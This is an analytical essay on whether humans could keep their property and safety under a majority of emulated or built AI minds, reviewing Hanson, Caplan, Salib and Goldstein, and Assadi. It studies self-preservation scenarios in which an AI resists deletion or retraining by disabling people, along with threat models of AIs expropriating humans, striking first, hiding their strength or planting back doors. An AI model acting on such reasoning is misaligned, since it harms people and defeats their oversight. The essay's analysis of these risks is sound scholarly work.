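The retired humans in Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) depend on their investments, rather than on their votes as Moravec's do. They also depend on a much larger population of digital minds choosing not to take those investments. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, supposes that brain emulations, which he calls ems, become cheap before anyone builds an AI from scratch that can do most human jobs. He then applies ordinary economics, assuming strong competition and little regulation. He presents the outcome as a forecast of what happens if nobody prevents it, and does not recommend it.

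### Wages, investments and cities

A company that needs a thousand engineers could scan one outstanding engineer and run a thousand copies. Its rivals could do the same, so copying would push wages towards the cost of running an em, which is below what a human needs to live. Hanson estimates that copying about a thousand people would be enough to bring nearly all wages within about four times that cost. Ems would be very close substitutes for people. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he argues that if they were much better at any jobs, they would probably be better at almost all jobs. Everyone would therefore have to retire at about the same time, perhaps within five years of the change starting.

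Human owners could nevertheless become rich. In a talk on the book, Hanson argues that once factories can make workers as quickly as they now make machines, the economy might double every month instead of every fifteen years or so, and investments would grow with it. If prices stayed level and savings doubled monthly, a retiree who spends $1,700 a month could live indefinitely on savings of $1,700, because they would grow to $3,400 by the end of each month and she would spend half. Hanson expects humans to own a shrinking share of the world's wealth, but he expects the value of that share to rise fast.

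Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, agrees with him about who would prosper. In *What the Future Holds* he sums up their shared view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon expected people to keep getting richer, while Thomas Malthus expected population growth to hold workers at subsistence. But Caplan thinks it almost impossible that the economy could double every month, because planning rules, natural resources and many other bottlenecks would prevent it. Slower growth would hurt humans with small savings. Cheap copies could push wages down even if the economy took ten years to double, and savings of $1,700 would then last a month.

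Hanson expects ems to leave most of the planet alone. A typical em would run a thousand times faster than a human brain, so short signal delays would feel long to it, and two ems would need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. He therefore expects ems to crowd into a few tall, hot cities full of computer hardware, where humans could hardly live. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he writes that ems could easily buy the rest of the Earth but would not care enough to bother, as long as they had energy, raw materials and cooling.

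This would spare humans much of the competition for land that could otherwise use up their savings. But the exception for energy could become large. If em cities started with a ten-thousandth of the energy the Earth can supply, and their use doubled every month, they would need all of it within fourteen months. More efficient hardware, which Hanson expects, would delay this.

### People with nothing to invest

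Nothing doubled every month is still nothing, and Hanson says plainly that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, Hanson proposes insurance against mass automation. Its designers would define the insured event, for example that the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before some set date. They would then take shares in a global fund of stocks, bonds and property, and split each share into two tickets, one that turns into the share if the event happens and one that does so if it doesn't. Since exactly one ticket will pay out, the two together are worth the same as the share. Workers would buy the tickets that pay after mass automation, and investors who thought it unlikely would buy the others. If a share cost $100 and the workers' ticket sold for $3, the price would imply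 a chance of very roughly 3%.

Hanson calculates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. That buys a payout of about one year's wages. In an economy that doubles monthly, $30,000 would be ample, but at an ordinary return of 5% it would earn only $1,500 a year. Workers would also get nothing if automation took fifteen years to reduce participation from 35% to 10%, even though they would end up just as poor.

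Hanson warns that relying on local taxes could fail badly. His tickets, like Albus's shares, would pay workers wherever the em economy settled, as long as the registers were kept honestly. One objection is that insured workers would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson replies that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance.

### Law before values

Hanson had already explained in 2009 why he trusted law to protect retired humans. He thought humans should choose their future robots the way a person would choose a foreign country to retire in. She would want low prices, people she liked, and neighbours who would not rob her. She would not pick a country because its people were weak or stupid, and would have little reason to study their answers to surveys about values. Similarly, Hanson thought that humans should want capable robots as trading partners while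 humans still work. Once the robots are far more capable, humans should mainly want them to respect property. He thought the safest arrangement was for robots to settle disputes with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

The comparison leaves out two safeguards of retiring abroad that humans would lack among ems. A pensioner can look up how a country has treated foreigners for the past fifty years, and can go home if it becomes hostile. Ems would also be numerous enough to outvote humans and change the law, or to revolt if they were unhappy enough. Hanson acknowledged that a host might reasonably worry about either risk from newcomers.

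The AI researcher Katja Grace replied that shared values could in principle be worth far more than shared law. Two people who each want pleasure for themselves have similar values in one sense, but neither gains from the other's wish. People would gain from a digital mind that wanted *other people* to have pleasure. Humans benefit from trade with the world economy, but they would benefit far more if its participants wanted above all to please them.

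Grace nevertheless agreed that law deserves more attention in practice. People cannot predict what a much cleverer mind will do, so it is hard to tell what it values, but easier to check whether it has kept a simple rule. We already treat companies this way, since an inspector can find out whether a factory dumped waste in a river but not whether its managers care about clean water. She made an exception for a single AI that quickly became stronger than everyone else, because nobody could then enforce a rule against it. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a later conversation in which Grace worried that most of the long-term future might go to values that produce nothing she considers good, and Hanson answered that human values have always changed.

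Poor humans would be more secure among minds that cared about them than among minds that only respected property. A law that protects property does nothing for someone who has none, and would even stop her taking food from those who have plenty, whereas minds that cared about her would feed her.

### Why ems might leave humans alone

Hanson compares humans in the era of emulations ("ems") to today's pensioners. Workers rarely rob pensioners, partly because the two groups have personal ties and partly because a government that voided pensioners' claims would destabilize the legal and financial systems everyone else relies on. In a passage quoted in Caplan's review for Econlib, Hanson suggests that ems may refrain from robbing humans for the same reasons, if they use the same or closely connected institutions and keep many direct social ties to humans.

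Hanson admits that ems do not expect to become human, but they would have retirees of their own. He thinks that an em's mind would grow inflexible after a subjective century or two of work, and that it could then retire cheaply by running much more slowly. A slow em living on savings would be vulnerable in much the same way as a human, and would want a stable society for the same reason. Hanson expects these retirees to be allies of humans.

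Ems could get around this protection by taking human property while leaving em retirees alone. The difference between a brain and a computer program is clearer than most legal distinctions, so an em pensioner might not see a law against human owners as a threat to her own savings. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson tries to prevent such a division. He wants humans and ems to use the same institutions, with as few rules as possible that treat them differently, and to live intermingled so that many alliances include both. This would be hard in the future he forecasts, where ems live in cities that humans cannot inhabit. Ems would also use em judges, because a case that took a human judge a year would last a thousand years for the ems involved. Humans would then depend on a legal system too fast for them to follow.

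Personal ties would reach only a small part of humanity. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. If each of those people cared about 500 others, the ems would have ties to at most half a million humans, or fewer than one in ten thousand. The ties might also fade, because an em career of one or two centuries would last five to eleven weeks in calendar time. Within a year, most working ems might have spent nearly all their remembered lives among other ems. Employers could restart workers from old scans with memories of a human childhood, but those workers would lack recent training. Hanson expects ems to feel gratitude towards humans but not much respect.

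### Caplan's calculation

Caplan's review puts a number on the danger that Bostrom and Shulman also see in digital timescales. Ems would live through millennia in one human year, and Caplan supposes that each of their generations has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. The chance that humans keep their property through one generation is then 0.995, and through a hundred generations it is 0.995^100, or about 0.61. The chance that they lose it within the year is:

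1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that "a reasonable hope" is different from "don't worry". He expects the em era to last only a year or two and says he can offer few guarantees about what follows. This does not answer Caplan's objection, because the 39% figure applies to the first year of the era. Caplan makes this point in a rejoinder on Econlib and asks whether the argument is wrong and, if so, why.

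The figure of 100 generations per year is open to question. At the speed Hanson considers typical, ems experience a thousand years in each calendar year. With 25 years to a generation, that makes 40 generations, and the annual risk falls to 18%.

The estimate also depends on whether risk builds up with the time that ems experience. If expropriation usually follows economic upheaval, the number of times the economy doubles may be a better measure. Twelve doublings in a year are equivalent to about 180 years of growth at today's pace. If the risk depends on something slower, such as how long it takes to move armies and build weapons by today's methods, a calendar year may add only a year's worth of risk. The table applies Caplan's figure of 0.5% per 25-year generation under each assumption.

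| What the risk grows with | Years of risk in one calendar year | Chance of expropriation in one year | Chance in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 1 | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Economic growth, doubling monthly | 180 | 3.5% | 7% |
| Em experience, at 1,000 times human speed | 1,000 | 18% | 33% |
| Em experience, with Caplan's 100 generations | 2,500 | 39% | 63% |

The risk of expropriation by law seems best measured in ems' subjective time. To cancel human shares, ems would need to form a party, win an argument and change a register, all of which they could do as fast as they think. Seizing farms and mines would take longer. Hanson also uses subjective time in his essay when he names wars and revolutions as the main long-run danger, since ems could fit a few millennia of history into a few calendar years. But ems might have fewer upheavals per subjective year than we do. An economy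 that doubles every month doubles only once in about 83 years of a typical em's experience, so their world would feel more settled than ours.

Nobody has evidence for the 0.5% figure. Hanson expects most ems to be mature, conscientious and agreeable, which should make them less inclined to rob anyone. But ems copied from the same original would form close-knit clans, and a coalition of a few hundred clans could agree on expropriation much more easily than billions of separate voters. In a shorter assessment for Econlib, Caplan adds that the risk would probably rise over time as ems developed their own identity and social network. To keep the risk below 1% a calendar year at Hanson's typical em speed, ems would have to expropriate humans less than once in 100,000 subjective years, about twenty times the length of recorded history.

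Caplan's formula also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of what happened in earlier ones. Suppose instead that nineteen in twenty possible em societies would never take human property, while the twentieth has a 10% chance of doing so in every generation. The average risk in the first generation is 0.5%, but over a hundred generations it reaches only 5%, because most of the possible societies carry no risk at all. Employers could help keep a society peaceful by continuing to copy the same few hundred people, although the laws and alliances around those people could still change.

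Caplan expects ems to leave humans in charge, not massacre them, because he thinks employers would copy the most docile workaholics they could find. In an answer that Hanson reproduces in *My Questions For Bryan*, Caplan says the whole analysis depends on which people get emulated. Hanson replies that ems may be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, but that creative and persuasive work needs people with initiative. His typical em is as exceptional as a billionaire or a head of state, and such people do not usually let others run things.

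Even if Hanson is right about the ems, the protection he describes is brief. A person of thirty might have fifty years to live, and his forecast covers two of those years. In his talk, he tells listeners to worry more about what comes after the ems than about whether the ems would spare them.

### If the majority are not copies of people

Hanson's case is stronger for ems than for AIs built from scratch. Ems could take over existing jobs, firms and legal roles without much redesign, and would already know how to use a court and why people keep contracts. Hanson expects AIs built from scratch to cause a more jarring change, in which new arrangements might completely replace the old ones. Such AIs would have no human relatives, and they might never need to retire, which would leave humans without their most likely allies, other retirees.

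Hanson's argument from law could also apply to AIs that are not emulations, because he meant it for robots with almost any values. AIs that owned property and had disputes with one another would need some way to settle those disputes. But they would not need to use human law, or to recognise claims that humans acquired before the AIs existed. Ems would inherit institutions that recognise those claims, whereas people would have to build the claims into the AIs' institutions early.

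It therefore matters whether ems or other human-level AI arrives first, and Hanson's guess that ems will looks doubtful. He asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries, while he thought ems might be ready within a century. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey thought a machine-learning system was most likely to come first.

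Even if ems came first, humans might still face AIs built from scratch. Hanson thinks such AIs could eventually outdo ems at nearly every job and so end the em era. He hopes that by then they would have absorbed parts of em minds and fitted into em institutions, which would have grown out of human ones. Human property would then have to survive two changes of majority, first to ems and then to AIs whose only link to humans was through ems.

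## Salib and Goldstein's proposal: peace through trade with AIs

Hanson thought humans should want capable robots as trading partners for as long as humans still work. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein develop that idea into a theory of how trade could prevent a war between humans and AIs. They consider AIs that have different aims from ours, can anticipate how people will react, and might win or lose a fight with humanity. They propose that such AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can. These rights are meant to keep humans safe, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the AIs are conscious.

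### Why each side would attack

Under current law, a company that builds an AI owns it and may delete or retrain it. The company has good reason to do so if, for example, the AI's aims overlap with its own by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. Either action would stop the AI from achieving its current aims, so the AI has good reason to resist. Because police and soldiers would side with the company, the AI also has a motive to disable people in general, not just its owner. A shutdown that benefits the company therefore puts everyone at risk.

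Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs, in which each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. For AIs, it means doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. A limited attack invites retaliation, so whoever attacks tries to defeat the other side permanently.

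| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AIs. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

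The numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters, and that order assumes that striking first brings a large gain. If defences were so good that a surprise attack yielded only 2,000, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and peace could hold without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

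Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, since they already expect deletion.

### Why promises of good treatment are not enough

Humans could promise not to delete AIs or rewrite their goals without need, while still making them work. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an AI that obeys under these terms gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. The resulting peace is odd because it depends on exploitation. If humans became kinder and stopped making the AIs work, the AIs could gain 5,000 from a surprise attack.

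The arrangement also fails if the payoffs change slightly. It has to leave the AIs with more than 1,000 and humans with more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a successful surprise attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no division can satisfy both sides.

The AIs might not believe even a workable promise from humans. Humans would lose whatever they gave the AIs under it, so the AIs would expect them to take it back once the loss became large. A contract not to fight would not solve this, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it.

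A digital majority's promise to keep paying human pensions would be just as hard to believe, because the majority would gain nothing from paying them unless it cared about humans.

### From one battle to many bargains

Trade avoids this problem because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein begin with an ordinary sale. Without enforceable contracts, the buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying, and the seller does best by taking the money and not delivering. Each expects the other to cheat, so they do not trade, and each gets a payoff of 1. If a court will make whoever breaks the contract pay compensation, both do better by keeping it, so they trade and each gets a payoff of 3.

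Humans could contract to give an AI computing time in exchange for a vaccine, and a court can enforce a bargain of that size. The AI also needs property rights, or its owner could confiscate what it earns. It needs the right to sue for harm too, because a buyer who could freely destroy it could threaten it instead of trading with it.

Conquest gives the winner 5,000, but it can happen only once. Each trade gives each side 3 and can be repeated, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade is then worth more than attacking.

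This calculation makes peace look more secure than it is. In the model, a player who attacks ends up with a total of 5,000, however much it had already earned. A real attacker would keep its earlier profits and add the spoils of war to them, so past trade gives it no reason not to attack. For peace to last, the trade still to come must at every moment be worth more than the spoils.

That depends on patience, which Salib and Goldstein leave out of the model. They suggest that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed. But suppose each side values a gain in the next round at a fraction d of the same gain today. Trade that continues forever is then worth:

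3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If a player discounts the future by more than 0.06% a round, no number of trades is enough. With one round a day, that limit is about 20% a year, which most people could meet. With one round a month, it is 0.7% a year, which would take unusual patience. Any risk that trade will stop has the same effect as impatience.

Mistrust could also start a war. Salib and Goldstein admit that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even after AIs have rights, since a player who is sure the other will attack should attack too. If future trade is worth 5,001, an AI that thinks there is a one-in-500 chance of a human attack does slightly better by striking first. If trade is worth 10,000, the AI should strike first only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is above five in six.

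Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans could force weak AIs to work for nothing, so paying them would be a costly sign of peaceful intentions, and more convincing than a promise.

### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on wages

The proposal requires humans to have something that AIs want to buy. Humans could sell land, metals and computers, but only once. For trade to continue indefinitely, human work has to remain useful to AIs that are better at everything.

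The usual argument that it will rests on comparative advantage, the principle that each party gains by doing the work for which it gives up least. Suppose an AI can design 20 molecules or inspect 10 server racks in one hour of computing, while a human can design 1 molecule or inspect 2 racks in an hour of work. The AI is better at both jobs, but inspecting 2 racks would take it a fifth of an hour, in which it could have designed 4 molecules. If it gives a human 2 molecules in exchange for inspecting the racks, it ends up 2 molecules ahead. The human receives 2 molecules for an hour in which she could have designed only 1.

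The example also shows the most she can earn. The AI will never give more than 4 molecules for her hour, because beyond that it would do better to carry out the inspections itself. If an hour of computing costs $100, a fifth of an hour costs $20, so she can earn at most $20 an hour. If better chips reduce the cost of computing to $10 an hour, she can earn at most $2. She still has a comparative advantage, and both sides still gain from the trade. But in a working year of 2,000 hours she would make at most $4,000, which is not enough if she needs $20,000 a year to live.

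Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, state that in a competitive market, the human wage for a job cannot exceed the cost of having a machine do it. They call labour economically redundant when machines can do any valuable task for less than it costs to keep a human alive. International trade theory does not address this possibility, because it takes each country's workers as given and deals only with how best to use them. An employer who can choose between people and machines also has to consider whether people's work pays for their food.

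The ceiling could fall quickly. Korinek and Juelfs assume that the cost of machines that replace a worker halves every two years, as a broad version of Moore's law would imply. They calculate that the cost would then fall from $1 billion to $1,000 in about 40 years, which is within a working lifetime.

Wages could fall below subsistence even if machines never learned to do everything. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which a human has to switch on the machines each morning. That labour is essential, but it takes only a few minutes, and millions of people competing to do it would drive down the pay. Jobs that people prefer other people to do, such as the priesthood, could keep wages up, but only if customers had the money to pay for them and could tell a human priest from a machine.

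Salib and Goldstein reply that computing might stay valuable however good AIs become. An AI that wants to find prime numbers, for example, will never run out of them, so it will always have a better use for its chips than maintaining server racks. It could pay humans well to do that maintenance if it is short of chips and does not need the food and energy they live on. Salib and Goldstein concede that the argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because it would then do better to seize the power stations than to leave humans any electricity.

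A shortage of chips may not last, since firms will keep building chips as long as the extra work the chips do covers their cost. Energy and materials, which humans also need, would then be the scarce resources. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might relieve an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors. But this would help humans only until the AIs had built enough machines to use the extra power.

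A wage below subsistence endangers peace as well as incomes. If a worker's labour is worth at most $4,000 a year and she uses $20,000 worth of land, food and energy, an AI that got rid of her would lose at most $4,000 worth of work and could take over the resources she used. So AIs lose their economic reason to keep humans alive as workers at roughly the point where humans can no longer live on their wages. Peace would then have to depend on what AIs would lose by fighting, or on some motive that doesn't require human labour, such as AIs' fear for their own property.

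### Talking to ants

People who doubt that advanced AIs would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who debated shared law and shared values with Hanson, argues in her 2023 essay *We don't trade with ants* that this is because we can't communicate with them. She says ants could do plenty of useful jobs, such as cleaning inside pipes or driving other insects out of a house, but we can't tell them what we want or agree on a price. AIs can talk to us, so that obstacle would not exist.

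Grace is right that a large gap in ability does not rule out trade, but being able to communicate does not guarantee it. People communicated with horses well enough to work with them for thousands of years, and they owned the horses rather than paying them. Korinek and Juelfs repeat the economist Wassily Leontief's comparison between human workers and the horses that tractors replaced. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, even though people could still give them instructions.

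Salib and Goldstein's proposed legal rights are meant to let humans and AIs make contracts with and sue each other, which humans and horses could not do. But even if ants could negotiate with people, people would hire them only while they cost less than small robots. Talking with humans could also take up a lot of an AI's time. To an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a one-minute conversation would seem to last almost 17 hours.

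### Does trade prevent war between states?

Salib and Goldstein cite research on human conflict to support their model. A 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found the same link in data on states from 1885 to 1992. Saumitra Jha compared Indian towns that had been medieval trading ports, where Hindus and Muslims had long done business together, with otherwise similar towns. He estimated that the ports were about a fifth as prone to religious riots between 1850 and 1950. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace.

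Merchants avoid countries that might soon be at war, so it is hard to know how much of the link between trade and peace among states is due to trade. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny accounted for this in a 2004 study and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. The Indian and Israeli findings are better evidence of cause and effect, but they concern neighbours and voters rather than rival powers that might destroy one another.

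Even if trade made war much less likely, the remaining risk might be too high. If trade halved the annual chance of a catastrophic war from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one such war over seventy years would still be about 30%.

The standard counter-example is the First World War. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and the two countries were at war the next year. The political scientist Dale Copeland explains such cases by the trade that states expect in future. A state that depends on imports will keep the peace if it expects them to continue, but may fight if it expects to lose them. Japan relied on American oil, and attacked the United States within months of losing access to it in 1941.

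AIs might have good reason to expect their trade with humans to end. If an AI forecasts that human work will be worthless to it in five years, it would lose only those five years of profits by attacking now. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation holds in their game only if there is no fixed last round. If both sides know when trade will end, each has a reason to attack just before then, or a little earlier if it expects the other to attack then.

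Germany's leaders expected Russia to become too strong to beat within a few years, and some preferred to fight while they could still win. James Fearon, in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this a commitment problem. The rising power may be willing to promise not to abuse its future strength, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise once it is strong.

Extending an example from Salib and Goldstein shows how this works. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the world's resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split of 45% for humans and 55% for AIs. Now suppose the AIs' chance of winning will soon rise to 95%. Humans could then expect only 4% from a war, and the AIs could reduce the human share to just above that. Humans who see this coming might fight today for an expected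 40%, although both sides would be better off if the AIs could bind themselves to the original split.

Growth could remove this temptation. If trade made the world twenty times richer in the meantime, 4% of the larger total would equal 80% of today's resources, which is twice what humans could expect from fighting now. Salib and Goldstein rely on such growth when they argue that gains from trade avoid the trap. But the argument works only while humans can still threaten AIs with some loss. If the AIs were certain to win without losses, they would have no need to leave humans any share.

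### The years in which trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein accept this limit, and offer rights mainly as a remedy for what they call moderate-power AIs. Humans can reliably control weaker systems, such as GPT-4, so these pose little danger that rights could reduce. AIs strong enough to defeat humanity while losing little themselves would have no reason to respect a contract. The middle range could be wide, and might include AIs far more intelligent than people, as long as they would lose a lot in a war or human work still saved them something valuable.

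AIs might not stay in that range. Salib and Goldstein worry that an AI could use its earnings to buy weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve itself. It would keep the peace until it no longer needed to, and then attack. Granting rights would then have delayed a war that humans might have won until they could no longer win it.

Salib and Goldstein also list rights that could make conflict more likely. A right to self-improvement could change the balance of power too quickly for anyone to trust an agreement. Privacy would let AIs hide their strength, and rivals who misjudge each other's strength are more likely to fight. Unlimited copying could produce a vast population of AIs that act together. They would therefore withhold all three rights, and forbid AIs to arm themselves or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. An AI that broke these rules could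 lose its money or its licence to trade, which would matter only to an AI with property. They also want humans to keep war damaging for AIs, for example with an imperfect off-switch or a device that could cripple the production of advanced chips.

These safeguards depend on humans still running the courts and being able to inspect the AIs. The limit on copying would also slow the growth of a digital majority. The proposal therefore suits the period before such a majority exists better than the period after. If it kept the peace until then, humans would have time to secure land and shares while AIs still had reason to trade with them.

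## Assadi's argument: AIs that own property will protect everyone's

Salib and Goldstein's bargain lasts only while AIs want to buy human work. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi tries to remove that condition. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He supposes that humans will eventually produce nothing and live entirely on income from their property. He argues that AIs would still leave human property alone if they owned property too, because they would not want anyone to start seizing property.

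### Why robbing one owner frightens the rest

Assadi treats secure property as a focal point, a rule that many parties follow because each expects the others to follow it. Under his proposal, any AI with reasonably stable goals could earn wages, make contracts and own land, shares and bonds. If some AIs then seized everything humans own, all other owners would learn that legal title no longer protects anybody, and would fear being next. They would work and invest less, so even the AIs that seized the property would find less to buy. The rule doesn't depend on AIs liking humans or trading with them.

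His main illustration is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it, and would win any war that followed. Each American outside Alaska would make a one-time gain of about $3,000. But American households own something like $170 trillion in property, so a 0.6% fall in its value would cancel the gain, and seizing a state's wealth would likely cause a much larger fall.

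Assadi's historical evidence is War Communism, the policies under which the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview by Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. The economic historian Alec Nove gives similar figures for output. By his index, large-scale industry in 1921 produced 21% of what it had in 1913, industry as a whole 31%, and farms 60%. But a world war and a civil war also reduced output after 1913, so confiscation caused only part of the fall.

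The recovery fits Assadi's argument less well. In 1921 Lenin let peasants sell their surplus again and legalised private trade, and output was back to about its pre-war level some six years later. Production revived once the people who still grew and sold things felt safer, even though the state gave back nothing it had taken from the old landlords and the shareholders of the big factories.

Assadi does not estimate how much fear it would take to deter AIs, but a simple model can. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, AIs own the rest, and income is proportional to wealth. If AIs discount future income at a rate of ρ a year, their property is worth (1 − h)/ρ to them. If they take everything, they get all the income, but the precedent adds a yearly risk q that they will lose it all themselves. That risk works like extra discounting, so their property is then worth 1/(ρ + q). Robbery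 does not pay if:

1/(ρ + q) < (1 − h)/ρ, or q > ρh/(1 − h)

If humans own 1% of wealth and ρ is 5%, AIs should not rob them if doing so adds more than about 0.05% a year to the AIs' own risk. If humans own 20%, the threshold is 1.25%. Humans would therefore become safer as their share of wealth shrank, since AIs would have less to gain. They would become less safe if AIs were more impatient, and AIs that think very fast might discount the future by far more in each calendar year. If ρ were 500%, the threshold for humans who owned 1% would be about 5% a year.

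The argument would fail completely if AIs were sure that nobody would ever rob an AI. In the formula, q would then be zero, and AIs would gain from robbing humans however little humans own.

The argument also depends on AIs having property to lose. Assadi expects them to earn high wages, invest their savings and eventually own most of the world's property. But if copying AIs pushes their wages down to the cost of running them, as Shulman and Bostrom think it may, most AIs would save almost nothing, and only the few that owned firms or land would have much reason to defend property.

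### Taking only from those who produce nothing

Filan doubts that AIs would be afraid. Americans can easily imagine themselves in the Alaskans' place, but AIs that did all the useful work might see an obvious difference between themselves and idle humans. The AIs could take property from owners who produce nothing without discouraging production.

Assadi answers by ranking humans at the bottom, with weak AIs above them, then middling AIs, then strong ones. The weak AIs still earn wages, but better models will eventually replace them, and they will then live on savings just as humans do. If they have helped to establish that anyone may rob those who are no longer useful, they will be robbed next. Every AI that expects a better one to replace it has the same worry. Hanson hoped that retired ems would side with retired humans, and Assadi's version needs only that AIs become obsolete, whether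 or not they want to retire.

Engineers might keep upgrading old AIs so that the AIs never became obsolete, but Assadi asks why engineers could not upgrade humans too, perhaps as emulations. Filan thinks this would probably be harder, because designers can build an AI to be easy to modify and keep a full record of its training, while nobody designed the brain. He also points out that progress might end with an AI that nothing can improve on. Assadi suggests that changing fashions could make even that AI obsolete, but admits that this is very speculative.

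Even if the best AIs had no fear for themselves, they might still need weaker AIs. Filan imagines the best AIs doing 60% of the work and weaker ones the other 40%. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher pay after seeing what happened to humans. Suppose humans had been receiving 1% of all income and the weaker AIs 40%. A 2.5% pay rise for the weaker AIs would then cancel what the strong ones had gained by taking the humans' share. But the strong AIs could also destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replies that computers are easier to wreck than land, so threatened AIs could destroy their own machines first. Small models may also remain the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, in which case the strong AIs would have to build new ones.

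This protection could still fail if weak AIs expect the strongest to rob them eventually whatever they do. They would then gain nothing by sparing humans, and might as well take human property while they can. An AI benefits from restraint only if later AIs are likely to follow its example.

Filan tests this argument with pigs. People who expect AIs to overtake them have the same reason to treat weaker creatures well that Assadi's AIs would have, yet people still kill pigs. Assadi answers that pigs cannot understand an offer or return a favour, and that most people have never thought about how future AIs will behave, whereas AIs will know that more AIs are coming. The point about favours is irrelevant, because in his own argument AIs spare humans out of fear of stronger AIs, not in return for anything humans do. His other point is better, but Filan's impression is that even most people who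 work on AI risk are not vegetarians.

They may simply realise that one person's dinner won't affect what AIs do decades later. An AI deciding whether to rob one human could reason the same way, so the rule would need enforcement. Assadi suggests that AIs might police one another. Without that, Filan fears a chain reaction. Even if each AI were very unlikely to take human property, one might eventually do so, and the others would then have less reason to hold back.

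### AIs that coordinate better than people

AIs that could easily reach agreements with one another might replace a rule protecting everyone's property with one that protected only AIs' property. Assadi thinks they would find this difficult even if perfectly rational, because they would have the same doubts about each other's strength and promises that can lead states to war. AIs could show each other their code, but neural networks are hard to interpret. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it.

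Filan notes that language and trade let humans cooperate in ways that animals cannot, and that it would be a strange coincidence if no further leap of that kind were possible. AIs might, for instance, simulate one another accurately enough to learn who would keep a promise. Assadi replies that people who understand only simple property can still keep it. Assadi's example is a man selling ice cream on a beach, who could not follow Amazon's legal structures or software, yet Amazon does not take his cart.

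The ice-cream seller, however, has the protection of a government that Amazon does not control and that he can help vote out. Humans among a majority of digital minds would depend on courts and police run by those minds.

Assadi also asks why AIs would divide humans from AIs, rather than draw some other distinction. Most visible differences between groups never lead to war, and coalitions could well include both humans and AIs. He thinks the division becomes dangerous when humans deny AIs all rights, and recalls that Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804, after its slaves had won their freedom. But "protect every AI" is as easy a rule to follow as "protect everyone". It would reassure the weaker AIs if they thought the strong ones had robbed humans because they were human, but not if they thought it was because humans were useless.

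### Conquerors who took part, and Tasmania

Assadi argues that stronger societies have seldom taken everything from weaker ones. The princes of Hyderabad kept their lands under British rule and lost them only in 1948, after independence. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. In a well-known story, the Mongols meant to kill the farmers of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. In all three cases, though, the conquered people were useful. Local rulers made a country easier to govern and farmers paid tax, whereas human rentiers would do neither for a digital majority.

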